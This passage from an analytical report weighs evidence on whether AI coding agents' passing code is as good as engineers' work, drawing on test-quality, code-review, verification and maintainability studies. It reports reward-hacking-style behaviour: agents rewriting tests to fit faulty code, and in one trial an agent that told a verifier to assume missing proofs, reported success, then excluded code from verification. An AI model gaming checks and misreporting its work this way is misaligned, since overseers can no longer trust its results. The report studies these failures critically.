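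The agents did about as well as people at checking for exact results. In a random sample of their files, 85% of the checks that the program could classify were strong ones, such as comparing an answer with a specific number, versus 88% for people. Agents tried awkward inputs more often. Zero appeared as an input in 27.7% of their files and 11.2% of people's. Agents' tests also contained more code that can make a test flaky, meaning that it passes on one run and fails on the next although nothing has changed. Their files averaged 0.41 warning signs of this, compared with 0.30 for people's.

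These results should carry little weight. The program could not read checks written in a common Python style, and it found recognizable checks in only 1,730 of the human files. Jhanglani and colleagues concede that this invalidates a direct comparison of the checks' strength. They also counted awkward inputs but did not test whether any of the tests would catch a bug. The study is reasonable evidence against the idea that agents write obviously worse tests than people, but it can't show that agents' tests are as good.

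The biggest difficulty with relying on tests is that the code and its tests may share a mistake. Suppose an agent reads "free shipping over $50" in an old note and writes a rule that charges for shipping on an order of exactly $50. If it also writes a test for that case, the test will require the charge, and the wrong code will pass. The same thing can happen to an engineer who writes both. A second person might have read the shop's promise differently and noticed the conflict, and so might a separate agent that had only the promise to work from.

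### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

StrongDM, whose rules forbid people to write or read code, designed its method to address these problems. McCarthy explains that an agent can rewrite a test in the codebase to match faulty code, so StrongDM often keeps its scenarios where the coding agents can't see them. Each scenario follows a user from start to finish. Willison compares this to hiring an outside team of testers, which is expensive but effective in traditional software.

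StrongDM also stopped grading its software as simply pass or fail. Much of that software contains AI, so the same request can produce several acceptable results. The team runs simulated users through the scenarios many times, and an AI model judges the outcomes. The score, which the team calls satisfaction, is the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user.

The product manages people's access to other companies' services, and running thousands of scenarios an hour against the real services would be slow, costly and sometimes dangerous. Agents therefore built working copies of six of these services, including Slack and Google Drive. Jay Taylor, who created the copies, explains in a comment reported by Willison that the team aimed to make each one fully compatible with the popular public software that developers use to connect to the real service. The standard for the copies therefore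 comes from outside the company.

The method handles two weaknesses of ordinary tests well. Scenarios cover features in combination, where the agents in SpecBench failed, and an agent can't easily memorize scenarios it can't see. But StrongDM's loop runs until the hidden scenarios pass, so each round gives the agents some information about what the scenarios require. In Ma's experiment, the test names and pass-or-fail results were enough. A team could guard against this by keeping a second set of scenarios to use only once, just before release.

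Because the satisfaction score is an average, it can hide serious failures in security software. If 9,900 of 10,000 runs would satisfy the user, the score is 99%. The other 100 might involve minor annoyances, or they might all let a dismissed employee open the company's files. The judge can also be too lenient, as the Remote Labor Index's AI judge was with newer models. According to Stanford Law School, no person at StrongDM wrote the checks or built the copied services either. If the copy of Slack and the code that uses it rest on the same misunderstanding, every scenario will pass.

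McCarthy's account gives no figures for the faults that customers found, so it can't show that the method works as well as review. The method is plausible, and an owner could test it cheaply by having engineers read a random sample of the changes and count the serious faults that the scenarios missed.

### Proof instead of samples

Formal verification covers every possible input instead of a sample. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must guarantee, in a language a computer can process. Software called a verifier then checks a proof that the code always meets the specification. No valid proof exists for the sorting routine that stops after two passes, so it could never be verified.

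A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may not match what was asked for. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. The paper's benchmark includes 182 cases in which the specification and the plain-English request disagree, and the code passes verification in all of them.

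AI models sometimes write specifications that are too weak. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex had to specify pairs of numbers with no common factor, but required only that the two not both be even, which allows 3 and 6. Models can also help catch such errors. Amster and colleagues had one model translate a specification back into English without seeing the request, and a second compare the two texts. Averaged over sound and faulty specifications, this method was right 88% to 93% of the time, depending on the language. A single model that saw the request and the specification together was right 80% to 84% of the time. Even with the better method, a person still has a good deal to check.

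*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes the largest practical trial, in which agents at the German security company secunet wrote and verified software for encryption and secure communication. A supervisor gave directions but wrote no code or proofs. One component, FrodoKEM, lets two computers agree on a secret key using a method that should resist quantum computers. It took about six hours of supervision, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable version. After allowing for review and for preparing the agents' instructions, Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving in human working time, but cautions that this rests on a single comparison.

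The verifier accepted every proof, but the software still had faults. For FrodoKEM, the proofs established only that the code would not crash or misuse memory. Ordinary tests against published answers revealed that the code encoded messages correctly at the smallest security setting but wrongly at the larger ones. In another component, the agent swapped two items in the recipe for a secret key. The proofs didn't catch this because nobody had specified the recipe, and the fault appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with an independent one. At one point, when the agent couldn't complete some proofs, it instructed the verifier to assume the missing facts and then reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent began excluding code from verification instead.

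If the verifier is sound and the specification is right, nobody needs to read the code to know that it behaves as specified. In *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, Hickey (2026) proposes that people review specifications of perhaps 15 or 25 lines and leave the code to the machine. To stop agents from weakening a specification, Hickey would lock it while they work, and would plant bugs in the code to check that the proof then fails. Most of the system doesn't exist yet, but Hickey did measure the cost of verification on five components. It multiplied the agent's cost by at most 2.9, and by less than 1.4 on three of them.

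If the highest figure held for the $20 change in the earlier example, the agent would cost $58. Half an hour spent reading the specification would add $60, for a total of $118, compared with $260 for the agent and two hours of code review. The saving depends on a specification that someone can read in half an hour, which is realistic for a sorting routine or a payment rule but much less so for a screen that customers should find easy to use.

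Even a perfect specification of the shipping fee would not distinguish between the shop's two fixes. A maintainer could tell them apart by reading the code, and maintainers do reject changes that pass every test.

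## Whether maintainers accept code that passes

A maintainer accepts a change by agreeing to merge it as it stands. This is a stricter standard than passing tests, because the maintainer knows the test results and also considers things like whether the change solves the right problem and whether the next person will be able to work with the code.

The reason for a rejection matters as much as the rejection itself. A rejection counts against premise 1 if the passing code doesn't do what the owner asked for, and against premise 2 if the code works but will be expensive to maintain. If the maintainer only dislikes the style, the rejection may not matter to the owner at all, as Lopopolo's team argues.

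### METR's blind review

In March 2026 METR published an experiment that compared passing tests with maintainer approval. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of past bug fixes. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. The code came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each change, and they either accepted it or requested changes, as they would in their normal work. They could not run the project's tests, but METR told them that the changes had passed. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient.

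The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. On average they rated these changes about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the objections must have been small. Reviewers differ in taste, and their judgment of the same code can change from day to day.

METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, reasoning that maintainers would have accepted only 68% of its changes even if all of them had been as good as the human ones. A model with a 34% acceptance rate therefore got an adjusted score of 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment because every human fix passes its own tests. METR counted any change that failed the tests as a rejection.

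The models' test scores were on average 34.9 percentage points higher than their acceptance scores before the adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of problems and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the changes that passed, compared with 68% of the human ones. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing changes, even allowing for noise in the reviews.

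METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty from sampling only 47 human changes. The true acceptance rate for human changes could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The gap would still be about 16 points at the low end and 30 at the high end.

METR sorted the maintainers' main objections into three kinds: the change did not properly solve the problem, it solved the problem but broke other code, or it worked but was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 gained little in acceptance over 3.7, but many of its failures were now only in code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models. The study therefore gives evidence against both premises, though with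 the later Claude models more of the objections concern premise 2.

METR notes that these results do not show the agents were incapable of acceptable work. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a change after a reviewer's comments, and the comparison used their final versions. METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the objections about quality and conventions.

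The evidence that the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance is growing is weak. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

### What it costs to repair a rejected change

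A rejected change can still save the owner money if it is quick to repair. METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, estimated the repair time for changes written by an agent using an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. It passed the human authors' tests, which it could not see, in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers read 15 of its changes, four of which had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge.

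All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't properly do the job. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing change mergeable, and 42 minutes per change across all 15.

At $120 an hour, the original work cost $156 per task. Repairing a passing change would cost $52, saving two-thirds, while the average repair across all 15 changes would cost $84, saving 46%. The two-thirds figure is probably too high, because it leaves out the time needed to review the change and find its faults, and because the tasks the agent passed may have been easier than average. If those four tasks had taken people an hour each, the saving would be 57%. The researchers who made the estimates do not maintain the projects, and METR calls the figures very rough.

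They can still be applied to the earlier example of a change that takes an engineer eight hours. If repair takes a third of that time, it costs $320. An hour of a colleague's review brings the total to $440, instead of the $240 assumed before, and reduces the agent's saving over the engineer from $700 to $500. Even if maintainers rejected every change the agent submitted, it could still be the better buy, provided that its repaired code costs no more to maintain than the engineer's.

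Savings estimated this way don't always appear in practice. Experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them in early 2025, though METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a material speed-up with more recent models. Repair should also have become easier since 2025. An agent can fix missing tests, missing documentation and bad formatting once somebody points them out, and a project can write down its rules for agents to read before they start.

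### Newer models and stricter rules

Tests now barely distinguish the best agents from one another. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) corrects the benchmark that OpenAI stopped recommending, and reports that the strongest systems fail fewer than 1% of tasks in the corrected version. Scores are lower and further apart when the grading includes a maintainer's objections.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built for this purpose by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. For every task they listed "blockers", faults that would stop them from merging a change. A change with any blocker scores zero. The score for any other change also depends on lesser qualities such as readability, so a model's average score is lower than the share of its changes that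 have no blockers.

Claude Opus 4.8, the best model when the benchmark came out in June 2026, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Because each set contains the next, these scores imply about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks and 55% on the middle 50. Both figures are approximate, since Cognition reports each score at whichever setting of the model did best. An owner in June would have had to rework few of the model's easy fixes but most of its hard ones.

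In one task, a maintainer reasonably rejected code that behaved correctly. The task asked for a single function to print every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the remaining lines directly to the error output, where the function also sends its text. Users see the same warning either way. But if somebody later changes the function to write warnings to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. The maintainer would not accept the code with this fault, which is the same kind as the shop's second 50.

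Lu and colleagues use an AI model to judge some code-quality criteria, and such judges can be too lenient. Some agents might also find a solution online. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the revised benchmark scores runs flagged for unfair internet use as zero. Cognition has since moved its public ranking to version 2.0.

More recent models still differ widely under rules of this kind. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven models on changes to codebases they had never seen, with grading rules that give no credit for work a reviewer would refuse. Four of the models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, are within 0.9 points of one another on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, but were spread over 34.8 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE. The paper calls this comparison indicative, because the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and scoring. The gap suggests that a buyer who chooses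 an agent by a standard coding score could pay for far more repair than expected.

De Icaza (2026), who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building text terminals, estimates in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* that AI plays some part in about 80% of the pull requests sent to the project. De Icaza writes that AI fixes have gone from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right over the past year.

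### Merge rates in real projects

Outside experiments, maintainers merge most of the pull requests that agents open. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects on GitHub had merged 71% of 33,596 such pull requests. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) found a rate of 77% in 489 popular Python projects up to November 2025, excluding pull requests that were still open.

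| Agent | *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 90% |
| Cursor | 65% | 54% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 76% |
| Devin | 54% | 38% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 69% |
| All five | 71% | 77% |

Codex accounts for most of the pull requests in both studies. Without it, the overall merge rates fall to 51% and 55%. The other agents rank differently from column to column, so the table is a poor guide to which is best. Merge rates also vary by type of change. In the larger study, projects merged 84% of documentation changes but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of changes meant to make a program faster.

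A merge on GitHub is weaker evidence than a maintainer's verdict in METR's experiment, because the code often gets no independent review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of human review. According to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), the typical Codex pull request got a decision in under an hour. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) studied 391 Java projects, where the median time to merge was 0.6 hours for changes made with agents and 9.7 hours for human ones. The median project had three stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) and three contributors. In a project that small, the person who merges an agent's change is probably often the person who asked for it.

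Review of agents' pull requests has since become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, in projects that use agents, the share of agents' pull requests with no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human ones. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which projects merged most of Claude Code's pull requests, but people first revised nearly half of those.

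Rejections are just as hard to interpret. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites research in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests showed a clear failure by the agent. A project may turn down good code because somebody else has already fixed the bug or its plans have changed.

Qi and colleagues checked whether maintainers' decisions matched what the code did. They collected 1,262 changes in which agents tried to make software faster. Maintainers had merged 57% of those no longer open, and they gave no reason for 61% of the rejections. Acceptance had little to do with the tests or measurements that came with a change. It depended much more on the agent's record in the project. Acceptance was between 31% and 37% for agents with little or no record and 70% for those with a good one.

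The researchers then ran some of the changes themselves. Of 30 merged changes, 18 achieved the claimed speedup, three gave a smaller speedup than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that no test covered. Of 23 rejected changes, only six achieved the claimed speedup. For one merged change, Devin reported cutting a calculation in the scheduling program Cal.com from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. Two maintainers looked at the change, and one merged it about an hour after it arrived, but nobody reported repeating the measurement.

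Acceptance is therefore evidence of quality beyond what the tests show, but it isn't proof. A busy maintainer can sensibly save time by trusting an agent with a good record, just as employers trust engineers with good records. This means a merge rate partly measures reputation.

Reviewers also seem to be warier of code when they know AI wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. For refactors, which rewrite code without changing what it does, 146 reviewers rated the AI-written change lower than the human one, and 21 rated it higher. For added tests, the numbers were 81 and 39. More experienced reviewers were no less wary. The survey overstates the effect of authorship because the question about AI always came second and mentioned an additional explanation from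 a human. Some of the wariness is reasonable, since the whole benefit of a refactor is to make code easier to work with, which passing tests don't show.

### Changes nobody needed

Code can also pass its tests, work as described, and be worth nothing to the project. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026), a maintainer of the data-querying program Apache DataFusion, still sees a lot of correct AI code that solves the wrong problem, solves a problem nobody has, or treats a symptom without fixing its cause. Open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October, and one account opened 12 in under three hours.

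Opening a pull request used to take effort, which maintainers could treat as a sign that the author cared about the project. Lamb argues that creating one now takes much less effort than reviewing it. If each of those 12 changes took half an hour to read, a maintainer would spend six hours on them, worth $720 at the rate used here. A change that doesn't benefit the project therefore has a negative net value once somebody reads it, however little the agent cost.

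Counts of "AI slop", meaning low-value generated work, depend on who does the counting. *Red Hat Funded a Report* (Rudra, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey suggesting that a quarter of incoming pull requests may be slop. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined only pull requests that maintainers had labeled as slop. Their number peaked in May 2026, and projects rarely merged them. Most of the maintainers gave no reason. The others gave reasons ranging from a failed build to a feeling that the code looked like AI, so projects have probably rejected some useful changes too.

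Some projects that use agents heavily have stopped accepting outside changes. MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, reports that the maintainers of Flue and the drawing tool tldraw refuse pull requests from outsiders, partly because AI usually wrote them, and prefer to have their own agents make the changes. In other projects, agents do everything except the final merge, which a human does. A stranger's agent may run on the same model as the maintainer's and write nearly the same code, but the maintainer chose their own agent's task, knows what it was told, and can send it back for another try.

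## Whether passing code is harder to build on later

Maintainers who reject working code for poor quality are predicting that it will be hard to change. Researchers can test that prediction by having someone change it.

Maintainability is how easily and safely people or agents can change code later. ISO 25010, an international standard for software quality, defines it similarly. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) argue that the time someone takes to make a later change is a reasonable way to measure it. Under this definition, a program's current behavior doesn't show how maintainable it is.

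If two programs behave identically but one costs twice as much to change, they are worth the same to an owner who never changes them. In the earlier worked example, upkeep cost $200 a year for five years, and the reviewed agent code came out $700 ahead of the engineer's. If the agent's code cost twice as much to change, its upkeep would rise by $1,000 over the five years, and the engineer's code would come out $300 ahead. Premise 2 would then be false for this buyer, even though the two programs behave identically.

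The result also depends on who does the upkeep. If agents did all of it at the $10 rate from the payroll example, a twelfth of what an engineer costs, the doubling would add only $83 over five years, and the agent's code would keep most of its advantage.

### What static measures miss

Waiting for future changes is slow, so engineers often use static measures, which software calculates from the source code without running it. Cyclomatic complexity counts the separate paths through a function. Cognitive complexity gives extra weight to conditions nested inside other conditions. CodeHealth, a commercial tool from CodeScene, scores each file from 1 to 10 and deducts points for more than 25 patterns that make code hard to follow.

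The shop's second fix would score slightly worse than its first because the exception for orders of exactly $50 adds a path. But the trouble came from writing the number 50 in two places, which a count of paths doesn't measure. A shipping rule with two different thresholds would get the same score.

A program's average scores can also improve while it becomes harder to navigate. In the experiment by Borg and colleagues, one developer used AI to add a feature to a program of about 2,500 lines and submitted 10,788 new lines, about 90% of them comments, tests and a styling library. The submission had the second-highest CodeHealth score in the experiment. Static measures help find places to look, but only later work on the code shows whether it is hard to change.

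### CodeThread: agents building on agents' code

A fairer comparison gives the same worker the same later task on both versions of the code. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents, using a method called CodeThread that starts from existing benchmark tasks, including those in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

The researchers first deleted the bodies of the functions that the task concerned, keeping only their names and inputs. An AI model described what the missing code should do, and an agent wrote new code to replace it. The new code had to pass every test that the human code had passed, but fail the tests for the benchmark task so that the task still needed doing. The same agent then attempted the benchmark task twice, once starting from the human code and once from its own.

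The researchers drew 1,377 suitable tasks in ten programming languages from four benchmarks. Their main comparison covers the 406 tasks for which all four models produced acceptable code in the first step. Adding up the results for the different types of task gives these totals:

| Model | Successes on human code | Successes on its own code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 216 | 191 | −6.2 points |
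| GPT-5 | 187 | 187 | 0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 | 173 | −9.6 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 | 192 | −6.2 points |
| All four | 832 of 1,624 (51.2%) | 743 of 1,624 (45.8%) | −5.5 points |

The largest loss was GLM 4.7's on SWE-Bench Pro, where its success rate fell by 13.1 points, from 45.2% to 32.0% (the figures are rounded). Across the sixteen combinations of model and benchmark, agents did worse on their own code in twelve, better in three and equally well in one. The gains were small. Claude's 6.2-point gain on FeatBench, a set of new features to build, amounts to one task, because only 16 FeatBench tasks were left in the comparison. GPT-5's 12.5-point loss there amounts to two. Each agent made only one attempt per task from each starting point, so some of these differences are due to chance.

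A loss of 5.5 points raises the cost of upkeep modestly. If an agent retries until it succeeds, it needs about 12% more attempts on agent code. If a person takes over whenever the agent fails, they have about 11% more changes to make. Upkeep of $200 a year would therefore rise by roughly $24, or 12%, whereas the agent in the worked example kept its advantage until upkeep rose by 70%. Even GLM's loss on SWE-Bench Pro means only 41% more attempts. These estimates assume that somebody notices each failure before release, and a failure that reaches users could cost far more.

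To find the cause of the losses, the researchers looked at 454 cases in which an agent succeeded from one starting point and failed from the other. The human code was the better starting point in 64% of them. Differences in the complexity and length of the first-step code did not predict which version would do better. The clearest sign was a change in how a function handled bad input or errors. Where the agent's version had changed this, the odds that only the human code led to success were 1.83 times as high.

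Suppose the shop has a function that looks up a product's price. The human version stops with an error if the product doesn't exist, while the agent's returns a price of zero. Both versions pass the tests, which look up only products that exist. Later, someone adds a feature that relies on the error to remove discontinued products from customers' baskets. The feature works with the human version, but with the agent's it leaves discontinued products in the basket at a price of zero.

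This explains only part of the loss. With the help of an AI judge, Patel and colleagues traced about a fifth of the failures they examined to such a difference in the agent's code, but they could not identify the cause of roughly three-quarters.

### SWE-Maintain: passing and failing code

In CodeThread, the agent's first piece of work had to pass its tests before anyone built on it. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) dropped that requirement. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents did the second and third tasks twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own, including any mistakes. The tests were hidden throughout. Five agent systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of results.

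Agents' success rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own changes. The rate fell for all ten combinations of system and model, by an average of 4.0 points on the second task and 7.2 on the third. On the first task, where both runs began from the same code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the later losses.

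The researchers also used a stricter standard, which required the agent to solve the new task and keep the tests for all earlier tasks passing. The two standards give quite different figures, so the table shows both. Each figure is the success rate on the agent's own changes minus the rate on the developers' changes.

| State of the agent's earlier code | Pairs | New task solved | New task solved and all earlier tests pass |
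|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | −5.6 points | −14.0 points |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | −7.6 points | −21.9 points |
| Passes all earlier tests, next task not already solved | 619 | −1.1 points | +2.7 points |

Most of the loss came from code that was already wrong. In one case, an agent had to make a program read a set of changes from text. Its code discarded the line endings when it split the text into lines, and failed the hidden tests. On the next task, the same agent found its faulty method in the codebase, copied it into a second place, and failed again. It solved that task when it started from the developers' code instead.

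When the agents' earlier code passed all its tests, the 14.0-point loss by the stricter standard became a 2.7-point gain for agents working on their own code (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1). Counting only the new task, the loss shrank from 5.6 points to 1.1 (95% interval −3.8 to +1.6). Pan and colleagues conclude that agent code that passes its earlier tests is as good a starting point as the developers' own. The first interval supports them, but the second is consistent with a loss of almost four points.

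On the tasks that agents solved from both starting points, they typically used only about 3% more tokens when they built on their own changes.

The claim that AI-generated code is worth as much as an engineer's work covers only code that passes its tests, so most of the 14-point loss doesn't count against it. A company can also avoid part of that loss by running all its earlier tests after every change, which the agents in SWE-Maintain could not do.

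Some code that passed its tests still caused trouble later. One project that reads schedules had to work with Python 3, which had dropped some names that the code used. The developers defined those names once for the whole file, while the agent replaced them only in the lines that its task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. By the third task, the project contained new code that used the old names, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agent because the developers had written the new code to suit their own version. A team working from the agent's version would probably have noticed the missing names as soon as it ran the new code.

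### Why the two results differ

The overall losses in the two experiments are almost the same, at 5.5 and 5.6 points, but the results for passing code differ. Agents in CodeThread did worse on their own code even though it had passed, while agents in SWE-Maintain did about as well.

Project size is probably the most important reason. An odd choice inside one function matters more when many other parts of the program depend on it. The median project in SWE-Maintain has 1,744 lines of Python, few enough for an agent to read most of them, and the developers' median change covered 17 lines in one file. In SWE-Bench Pro, the human solution to the second-step task changed an average of five files and eleven functions. SWE-Bench Pro supplied 64% of the tasks in CodeThread's main comparison but about 79% of the net loss. Agents also lost more on refactoring (8.2 points on average) than on bug fixes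 (4.1 points).

Sequence length is a weaker explanation. SWE-Maintain has three steps and CodeThread two, and a longer sequence gives hidden weaknesses more time to cause trouble. SWE-Maintain's result for passing code should therefore have been worse than CodeThread's, but it was better.

The models may matter too, since SWE-Maintain used GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which are newer than the models in CodeThread. Newer models might write code that is easier to extend, or cope better with awkward code. Nobody has run the same models through both experiments, so the effect of the models is unknown.

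The experiments also selected passing code differently. In SWE-Maintain, an agent's code was included in the passing group only if the agent had done well on its earlier tasks, which favors easier sequences. Even when they started from the developers' code, agents met the stricter standard on 54.3% of the tasks in that group, compared with 23.7% of the rest. Agents may therefore find their own code easy to extend mainly on easier projects.

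CodeThread's selection of code and tasks may bias its results against agents. It excluded any rewritten function that already solved the second task, and those rewrites may have been some of the agents' best work. Its tasks also come from public benchmarks, and a model that has memorized the original fix can apply it directly to the human code but has to adapt it to its own code. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that leading models had memorized some of the fixes.

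The two experiments suggest that in small projects, agents can extend passing agent code about as easily as human code. In larger projects, a moderate loss seems more likely than none. Neither result is close to the doubling of costs in the thought experiment.

### People extending code written with AI

Agents and people may find different things hard, so these results might not hold for human maintainers. The best evidence on people comes from Borg and colleagues, who ran a two-phase experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java program for finding recipes, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. Every first-phase solution had passed its acceptance tests.

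The developers who extended AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for the others. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56), with a 95% interval from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The two groups' final code had nearly the same CodeHealth scores (8.49 and 8.44) and the same median test coverage, which is the share of the code that the tests run.

The researchers planned for 128 people in the second phase but had only 75, which gave them a 17% chance of detecting a small difference. About half of all participants did not finish in one sitting, so many of the times are their own estimates. Still, the upper end of the interval is a slowdown of about 22%, so the data are evidence against a doubling of the work time in a program this small.

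The participants worked in late 2024, mostly with assistants that complete lines or answer questions, so the result may not apply to code that agents write on their own. The lead researcher works for CodeScene, which sells tools for managing code quality.

Everyone in the second phase was new to the code, so the results leave out the advantage of having written it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) measured how well people understood code they had produced. They asked 54 computer science students to build a variation on tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half used an agent that edited their files. The other half used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

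The agent's users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. Everyone then had to add features without the agent. The agent's users did only slightly better, although they began with more complete programs. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first program, the agent's users did worse than the others. Six students who accepted the agent's changes automatically answered 62% of the questions correctly, while seven who approved changes file by file answered 78%. Those seven already knew somewhat more about web programming, so reviewing the changes may explain only part of the difference.

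Students working on a small game for less than an hour are a poor guide to how a professional team would do. But the experiment supports the earlier point about the payroll system, that employers pay partly for the knowledge an engineer gains by writing code.

### What happens to AI-written files in real projects

Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, tracked every change made through January 2026 to 508 files created by AI agents and 508 created by people in the same 100 open-source projects. All the files were created before August 2025.

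The AI files received 1,543 changes and the human files 1,695, or about 3.0 and 3.3 per file. The difference was largest in the first month, when AI files received about half as many changes as human files, and it narrowed from the fourth month. Changes to AI files also tended to affect a smaller part of the file. Bug fixes made up 11.7% of the changes to AI files and 16.8% of the changes to human files, so AI files had about 36% fewer fixes per file. New features were the most common reason to change an AI file.

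The simplest explanation is that the AI files had fewer faults. But Sawada and colleagues note that developers may have avoided changing AI code because they found it hard to understand, or that some of the files may have been little used. Teams may also have given agents the less important files. All of these would reduce the number of changes without making each change cheaper. If an AI file needed three changes at $240 each and a human file needed four at $120, the AI file would do better on this study's measure but cost more to change, $720 compared with $480.

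People made 83% of the changes to AI files and 93% of the changes to human files. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers identified agents by account name and could not detect undeclared AI use. They also excluded OpenAI's Codex, whose changes they could not tell apart from a person's. The records end in January 2026, and agents have taken over much more of this work since then.

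### If agents do the maintaining

Code that is easy for people to change is worth less when people do less of the maintenance. In the thought experiment, agent code that cost twice as much to change lost its $700 advantage when people did all the upkeep. If people did 83% of the upkeep and agents did the rest at a twelfth of the price, the doubling would still add $844 over five years, so the engineer's code would be the better buy. The two would break even if people did about two-thirds of the upkeep. If people did only a fifth, the extra cost would fall to $267 and the agent's code would clearly be the better buy.

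People will probably still do the hardest fifth of the maintenance, though. They step in when an agent has failed several times, when the fault is urgent, or when an auditor wants an explanation. They then have to understand code they may never have read, and an hour of delay may cost the owner much more than the engineer's $120. Readable code is therefore worth more than people's share of the maintenance hours suggests, especially in a program whose failures are expensive.

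Coding agents seem to gain only a little from tidy code. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, built six pairs of codebases with the same behavior and architecture but different levels of tidiness. They had agents either clean up a messy codebase or add duplicated logic, unused code and overlong functions to a clean one. In one pair, the analysis tool SonarQube found 94 problems on the clean side and 2,825 on the messy side. Claude Code then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each side, for a total of 660 attempts.

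The coding agent passed the hidden tests equally often on clean and messy code. On clean code it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens, which would save about $1.50 on a change that costs $20, and it went back to files it had already edited 34% less often. The researchers work for SonarSource, which sells the code-quality tool SonarQube and would benefit from a larger effect, so their finding that cleaner code didn't improve the pass rate is more believable.

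A saving of $1.50 per change would seldom justify paying an engineer to tidy code that only agents will work on. Agents can do the tidying themselves, as they did for half of the pairs in this experiment. But both versions in each pair had the same architecture, so the experiment measured only the cost of untidy code within a sound structure. Changing the structure of a large program is much harder than cleaning up its functions.

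## Choices of architecture that tests do not check

A program's architecture is its division into parts and the rules for how those parts depend on each other. One such choice is which part stores the customers' addresses, and whether other parts may read them directly or must go through that part. These choices rarely change what the program does today, so a test that runs the program and checks its output will usually pass whether the choice was good or bad. The difference appears when the owner's needs change, and then only for some changes.

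### Two billing systems and a second currency

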